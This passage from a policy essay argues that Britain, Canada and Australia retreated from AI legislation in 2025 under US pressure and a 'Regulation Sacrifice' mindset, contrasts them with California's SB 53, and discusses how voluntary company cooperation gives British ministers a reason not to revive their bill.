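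The timing also suggests a common cause. Britain, Canada and Australia all retreated from legislation in 2025, although their voluntary arrangements were quite different. That was the first year of Trump's second term, when his administration was attacking foreign regulation of American technology companies. British ministers reportedly delayed their bill to align with Washington, and the US government wrote to the European Commission to complain about the code.

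Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a wider belief behind such decisions, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Policymakers who fear that China or the United States will dominate AI remove safeguards that might slow their own country down. Abiri thinks this makes everyone less safe. If he is right about their motives, many governments would have hesitated to pass laws even if no company had made voluntary commitments.

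California passed SB 53 in the same year and under the same president, so American pressure did not make a law impossible. But California had less reason than other places to fear losing access to AI, because many of the leading developers are based there. A British minister, by contrast, has to consider whether a company might launch its model elsewhere.

Britain comes closest to replacing binding rules with voluntary engagement. In 2024 the science department made it official policy that a law would depend partly on whether voluntary measures were working. Yet when ministers delayed the bill in 2025, the reported reasons did not include the companies' good conduct. Reynolds's argument in December 2026 does rest on voluntary cooperation, because the access he fears losing exists only through it. This cooperation probably did not stop the original bill, but it has given ministers a new reason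 not to revive it.
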